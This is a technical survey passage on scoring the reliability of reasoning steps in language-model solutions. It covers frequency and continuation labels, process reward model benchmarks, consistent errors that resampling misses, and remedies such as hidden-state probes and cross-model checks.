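| FELM, 5% | 1.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.85 |
| FELM, 10% | 2.80 | 1.50 | 1.29 | 2.85 |

On MATH, frequency was the worst of the three features at every setting from 3% to 10%. It did somewhat better in the researchers' other run, but even there it beat position only at the 5% setting, by 1.44 steps to 1.41.

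Position probably works by separating good solutions from bad ones, rather than good steps from bad ones. When position was the score, the tuning gave 70% to 100% of the weight to a step's descendants, the steps that rely on it. At 100%, a step's score is the median position of its descendants, which is high in long solutions. A feature that detects entirely invented solutions can also perform well without detecting errors in otherwise sound ones.

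Only about 38 of the 202 MATH solutions contained an error, and at strict settings the cutoff depends on the few of these with the lowest risk scores. The table therefore shows mainly how each feature performs on its worst cases. Hittesdorf and colleagues also report the gap between the average scores of true and false claims, which was 0.14 standard deviations for frequency scoring at the 5% setting. If both groups followed bell curves with that standard deviation, the gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.54. The conversion is rough because frequency scores don't follow bell curves, but it suggests that support frequency ranked the steps of GPT-5-mini's solutions little better than chance. The same conversion gives the learned scores AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.66, depending on the setting.

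Frequency scoring did much better on FELM. It kept roughly twice as many steps as either rival, and from 6% to 8% it also beat the learned combination. Hittesdorf and colleagues attribute this to FELM's shorter solutions, but there may be another reason. FELM dates from 2023 and came with its claims already written, while GPT-5-mini did the frequency scoring. If GPT-5-mini also wrote the fresh answers, the score measured agreement with a newer and probably stronger model rather than a model's agreement with itself.

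### Continuation frequency against human and model labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, ran a larger test of continuation frequency in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They were training a process reward model, a verifier that scores each step of a solution. As in Math-Shepherd, they sampled eight continuations from each step and called the step wrong if none reached the reference answer.

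They labelled 860,000 solutions this way, then had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judge the steps of the same solutions. People had labelled a third set of about 264,000 solutions. They trained a 7B verifier on each set and tested all three on *ProcessBench* (2024), which contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, with the first wrong step, if any, marked by human experts. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds the first error and the share of correct solutions that it accepts.

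| Source of the training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model as judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The verifier trained on continuation labels was the best on grade-school problems and by far the worst on olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, it found the first error in 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted 41.3% of correct ones, compared with 24.7% and 97.1% for the verifier trained on model judgements.

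Problem difficulty explains at least part of this. Suppose a correct step on a hard problem leads to the right answer in 10% of continuations. All eight sampled continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the step will then be labeled wrong. A verifier trained on such labels learns to reject correct steps on hard problems.

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because the solutions are the same and only the labels differ. But this comparison measures the trained verifiers, not the labels themselves. Zhang and colleagues also applied a filter that compares the labels more directly. Of the 860,000 solutions, they kept only the roughly 40% where the continuations and the judge agreed on the location of the error. In the other 60%, at least one method was wrong, but the filter doesn't show which. A verifier trained on the solutions they kept did about as well on *ProcessBench* as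 one trained on all the judge's labels.

The verifier got worse with every increase in the share of successful continuations that a step needed to count as right, so the best rule was to reject a step only when all eight continuations failed. This suggests that, among steps with at least one successful continuation, differences in the success rate reflect the difficulty of the rest of the problem more than the correctness of the step.

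### Right answers from wrong steps

Continuation labels are especially unreliable when a solution contains an error but still reaches the right answer. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Among the *ProcessBench* solutions with correct final answers, the share with at least one wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

When a solution contains a wrong step but still reaches the right answer, it shows that a continuation from that step can succeed, so the step has some chance of being labeled "right". Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a verifier trained on the Math-Shepherd data. It found the error in 9.6% of these solutions for MATH, 4.3% for OlympiadBench and 1.2% for Omni-MATH. The verifier trained on human labels found it in 50.0%, 31.7% and 28.2%, respectively.

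Tests on final answers would not have shown any of this. When the three verifiers from the table above chose among eight solutions to each problem, their order reversed. Continuation labels gave an average accuracy of 65.9%, the judge's labels 65.3% and human labels 64.9%. An ordinary vote got 66.2%. This test credits a verifier for accepting a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps, and penalizes it for correctly rejecting that solution. For the same reason, the gains in final-answer accuracy that papers report for step scores are weak evidence that the scores identify wrong steps.

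### What the other tests measure

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a score similar to regeneration frequency. The score is the share of new continuations, sampled from just before a step in a reasoning trace, that a judge finds consistent with the original step. Strict regeneration would give the model only the premises, but here the model sees everything it has written so far, including any earlier errors. The study tests whether the confidence a model expresses matches its actual confidence. A model that repeats a false step every time and sounds certain about it would do well on this test, so the study can't show whether the score finds wrong steps.

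*Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) compares scoring single steps with scoring the whole response, in dialogues and tasks where a model uses tools. Scoring single steps generally improved error detection and exposed some correct answers that came from faulty reasoning. These results support step-level scoring, but they don't show that frequency is the right way to do it.

### Errors that most samples repeat

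The main reason a wrong step gets a high score is that the model repeats the error. Suppose a model has a misconception, such as a wrong formula, and uses it in 95% of its samples. Five independent samples all agree on it with probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

so the error gets a perfect score about three times in four. At least four of the five agree 98% of the time.

When a model has a 95% chance of making the same error in each sample, drawing more samples makes a fixed cutoff of 0.9 less likely to catch it. The error passes 77% of the time with five samples, 92% with 20 and 99% with 100, because larger samples estimate the true agreement of 0.95 more precisely, and 0.95 is above the cutoff.

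Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined and counted consistent errors (they say "self-consistent") in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They had a model answer each question once with greedy decoding and 15 times at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, according to a classifier that checks whether two answers entail each other.

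This definition is stricter at higher temperatures. At temperature 1, a misconception with probability 0.95 would appear in all 15 samples only 46% of the time. If the misconception depends on a single choice between two tokens, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises its probability to 0.997, and it would then appear in all 15 samples 96% of the time. The number of consistent errors therefore depends partly on the sampling settings, as any frequency score does.

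Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 72B and Llama models from 1B to 70B on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Consistent errors, which resampling can't reveal, therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

Training models to reason at length may have a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares models with and without such training and reports that reasoning concentrates errors, which would make wrong samples agree more often. The paper also measures how much this hurts voting. The result was in the expected direction, but the p-value was 0.10, and the researchers call it supporting rather than confirmatory.

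### How detectors cope with them

Tan and colleagues then tested several error detectors on four models (Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12B Mistral model) and both sets of questions. They compared correct answers once with consistent errors and once with inconsistent ones. The AUROCs over the eight combinations ranged as follows:

| Detector | Consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
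|---|---|---|
| Agreement in meaning among ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The first row follows almost entirely from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected these errors because all their samples agreed, so correct answers can tie with them but hardly ever beat them. If a share $c$ of the correct answers also has full agreement, the AUROC is about $c/2$, which can't exceed 0.5. The average in that row is 0.46, as we would expect if 93% of the correct answers had full agreement. (Values slightly above 0.5 are possible because the detector's own samples may vary a little.)

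The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't count samples, yet each of them also did worse on consistent errors. An error that a model repeats every time evidently also resembles knowledge in the model's token probabilities and, to a lesser degree, in its internal states.

All of this concerns short answers to factual questions. A model may repeat a false belief about chemistry more reliably than a slip in multiplication, so the share of consistent errors could be lower among reasoning steps. Some reasoning steps do contain consistent errors, though. Hittesdorf and colleagues describe an incoherent MATH solution in which the false claim "The integer represented by the input is greater than 0" had the maximum frequency score of 5. The frequency filter kept this claim and the solution's other six.

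Their learned scorer rejected all seven claims, and they say it penalised the false one because it was isolated in the graph. That explanation is doubtful because the feature values list the claim as having both no incoming edge and one incoming edge. Without the penalty, its score would rise from 0.54 to 0.79, still far below the 2.66 of a correct claim from another solution. The two scores differ mostly because of connectivity and position, so a false claim late in a well-connected solution could have passed.

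### Correct steps that few samples contain

The correct claim with the score of 2.66 shows the opposite failure. It comes from a 12-step solution in which every step was right. GPT-5-mini used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. This method is less common for this kind of problem, and the model rarely used it again. Several key steps therefore had a frequency score of 0. At the 6% error setting, the frequency filter removed all 12 steps, while the learned combination kept nine.

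A correct step that appears in 10% of fresh answers has a 59% chance of appearing in none of five samples. When that happens, it scores lower than nearly every wrong step, including errors the model makes only occasionally. More samples would bring its score closer to 0.1, which is still very low. Regeneration should handle such steps better because it starts from their premises.

How often this happens depends on how much correct solutions have in common. *ConsensusBench* (2026) reports that correct solutions vary widely in form but tend to reach the same necessary intermediate conclusions, and it replaces the vote on final answers with a vote on these conclusions. If that holds generally, the steps that a filter wrongly removes will mostly be optional ones. However, a step that is optional for the problem may still be essential to a particular solution, as the Vieta steps were, because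 another route can avoid it.

### Why a good average can hide the worst errors

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement on final answers tracks their accuracy across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but notes that agreement isn't a probability of being correct. This is compatible with everything above, because agreement can track accuracy on average and still miss the most confident errors.

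Suppose 100 steps from ten solutions get these scores:

| Frequency score | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 64 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong steps | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The AUROC is a respectable 0.80, and 94% of the steps with a perfect score are right. But keeping only those steps, the strictest cutoff short of rejecting every step, still leaves four wrong steps and removes 16 right ones. If the four wrong steps belong to different solutions, four of the ten filtered solutions contain an error.

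Removing the four consistent errors would raise the AUROC to 0.90, and also removing the eight correct steps that appeared in no other sample would raise it to 1. Strict filtering discards those rare correct steps, a loss the user can accept, but it doesn't remove the consistent errors.

An AUROC can also be split by type of error. If a share $c$ of the wrong steps are consistent errors, then

$$\text{AUROC} = c \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{consistent}} + (1-c) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}$$

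provided that both parts use the same right steps. In the results of Tan and colleagues, agreement averaged 0.46 on consistent errors and 0.88 on the others. With those values, the overall AUROC would be 0.84 if a tenth of the errors were consistent and 0.67 if half were. A score can thus get worse as a model improves, simply because the errors that are easy to detect disappear first.

A larger share of consistent errors may explain why, in the test by Arana and colleagues, agreement separated right from wrong answers less well for GPT-4o (AUROC 0.64) than for the smaller GPT-4o mini (0.79). They point out that GPT-4o made few errors. That makes its AUROC uncertain, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.77, but doesn't by itself lower it. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.80 in the same test, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

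### Samples from a second model

An error that one model makes consistently may not recur in a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made consistent errors. For factual questions and this pair of models, comparing answers with the second model could therefore raise doubt about roughly nine in ten of the errors that resampling misses. The same effect may explain why frequency scores did well on FELM, if GPT-5-mini was checking an older model's claims.

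This approach misses the remaining tenth. Models learn from much the same text, so they can share a popular misconception, and their agreement then looks like strong evidence for a false step. Whether 9.6% is high or low depends on how often the Llama model makes consistent errors overall. If it does so on 5% of all questions, the two models share errors more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. Results from a single pair of models also can't show how much overlap to expect between two models that are closer in ability or training. The 9.6% figure excludes questions on which the second model makes the same error in only some of its samples.

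Mixing samples from two models also changes what a middling score means. With five samples from each model, a step that the first model always produces and the second never does scores 0.5, whether the step is right or wrong. A weak second model would therefore lower the scores of many correct steps on hard problems, much as a weak model does when it writes the continuations.

### Checking each inference separately

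Another option is to ask a model to check each inference, as *SelfCheck* and ARES do, instead of counting how often a step recurs. The choice of model matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores on *ProcessBench* for models that judged the steps of a solution, with averages of 61.9 for GPT-4o, 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and 87.9 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model. On the hard Omni-MATH problems, o1-mini found the first error in 74.8% of flawed solutions, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct found it in 36.6%.

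These judges usually examined another model's work. A model that checks its own work may approve its own misconception. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a model's verdict on its own answer detected consistent errors better than agreement did, but its AUROC was still only 0.53 to 0.75.

Sampling can also be combined with a judge model. The 7B verifier that Zhang and colleagues released was trained on solutions where the continuations and the judge gave matching results. It scored 73.5, compared with 61.2 for the much larger model used as the judge. Continuation frequencies still seem to contain useful information about steps, provided that another method removes their worst labels.

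*NCV* (2025) proposes a form of checking that takes less compute and tests it on *ProcessBench*. The method breaks a solution into nodes and asks for three yes-or-no judgements of each, with at most four tokens per judgement. Using three judgements reduces the noise in the checker's verdict, just as drawing more samples reduces the noise in a frequency. If the checker has learned the misconception behind a wrong step, all three judgements will probably be wrong.

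### Reading hidden states

A probe predicts correctness from a model's hidden states, or internal activations, so it doesn't need the model's sampled answers to differ. Tan and colleagues found that probes detected consistent errors better than the other standard detectors they tested. Part of that advantage came from training on questions similar to the test questions. When they trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC on consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

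Their own remedy combines a probe with a second model. They have another model read the question and the first model's answer, train a probe on that model's hidden states, and take a weighted average of the two probes:

$$\text{error score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{answering model}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second model}}$$

Having a second model process the answer raised the AUROC for consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93 on familiar data and between 0.79 and 0.88 on the other dataset. This takes less compute than sampling from two models, because the second model processes the answer only once.

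Larger second models improved detection more. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the AUROC on consistent errors was 0.825 with its own probe alone, 0.845 after adding a 3B Llama model and 0.879 after adding a 70B one instead. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best value of $\lambda$ was 1, so the answering model's own hidden states added nothing. In that case, one could apply the method to a closed commercial model, as long as the second model is open.

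Moving from answers to steps requires labels for steps, and those labels may record more than correctness. *ChainUQ* (2026) trains a small network on a model's internal features. A stronger model provides the labels by judging whether the context supports the step, whether the step fits the preceding ones, and whether it helps to reach the conclusion. A true statement that the solution never uses could fail the last test, so a low score need not mean that a step is wrong. *Thought calibration* (2025) trains probes on the steps of three reasoning models to decide when the models can stop. Some of its labels record whether a step attempts an answer, correct or not, and whether it adds anything new. Both papers show that one can train a probe on single steps, but a probe for wrong steps would need labels that record only correctness.

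### Ranking competing solutions

The last group of remedies still uses repeated samples but does more than count them. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) has a model compare its own solutions in pairs and pick the better one each time. A statistical model turns these choices into rankings. The researchers then measure how much the ranking changes when they repeat the procedure and how close the solutions are to one another within a single ranking.

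*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, on eight benchmarks with five samples per question. The task was to identify questions on which at least one of the five samples was wrong. Adding two ranking measures to the spread of answers improved detection in logic and mathematics, but the ranking measures were uninformative in factual retrieval. Unstable rankings were associated with wrong answers, whereas close competition within a ranking was associated with right ones on reasoning tasks, perhaps because several good solutions are hard to tell apart. This fits the earlier point about correct but rare steps, since variety among solutions isn't by itself a sign of error. Like most of these tests, this one scores questions, not steps.

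In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) train a small model to rank candidate answers using five features, including an answer's share of the vote, its length, and how much intermediate reasoning the samples that reach it share. With Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, ranking 18 samples was more accurate than an ordinary vote among 99. On MATH500, the method was only competitive with others.

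The most frequent answer can be wrong. In one example, a model asked who wrote the novel *Intensity* named Stephen King in 47 of 99 samples and Dean Koontz, the right answer, in 42. King ranks first by frequency and also by a second feature, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the average of all the answers. A ranking could put Koontz first only by combining these features with other signals.

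The right answer received 42 votes, nearly as many as the wrong one. But if a model gives the same wrong answer in all 99 samples, there is no other answer to rank above it. Similarly, comparing sampled solutions can't reveal an error in a step that they all get wrong in the same way.
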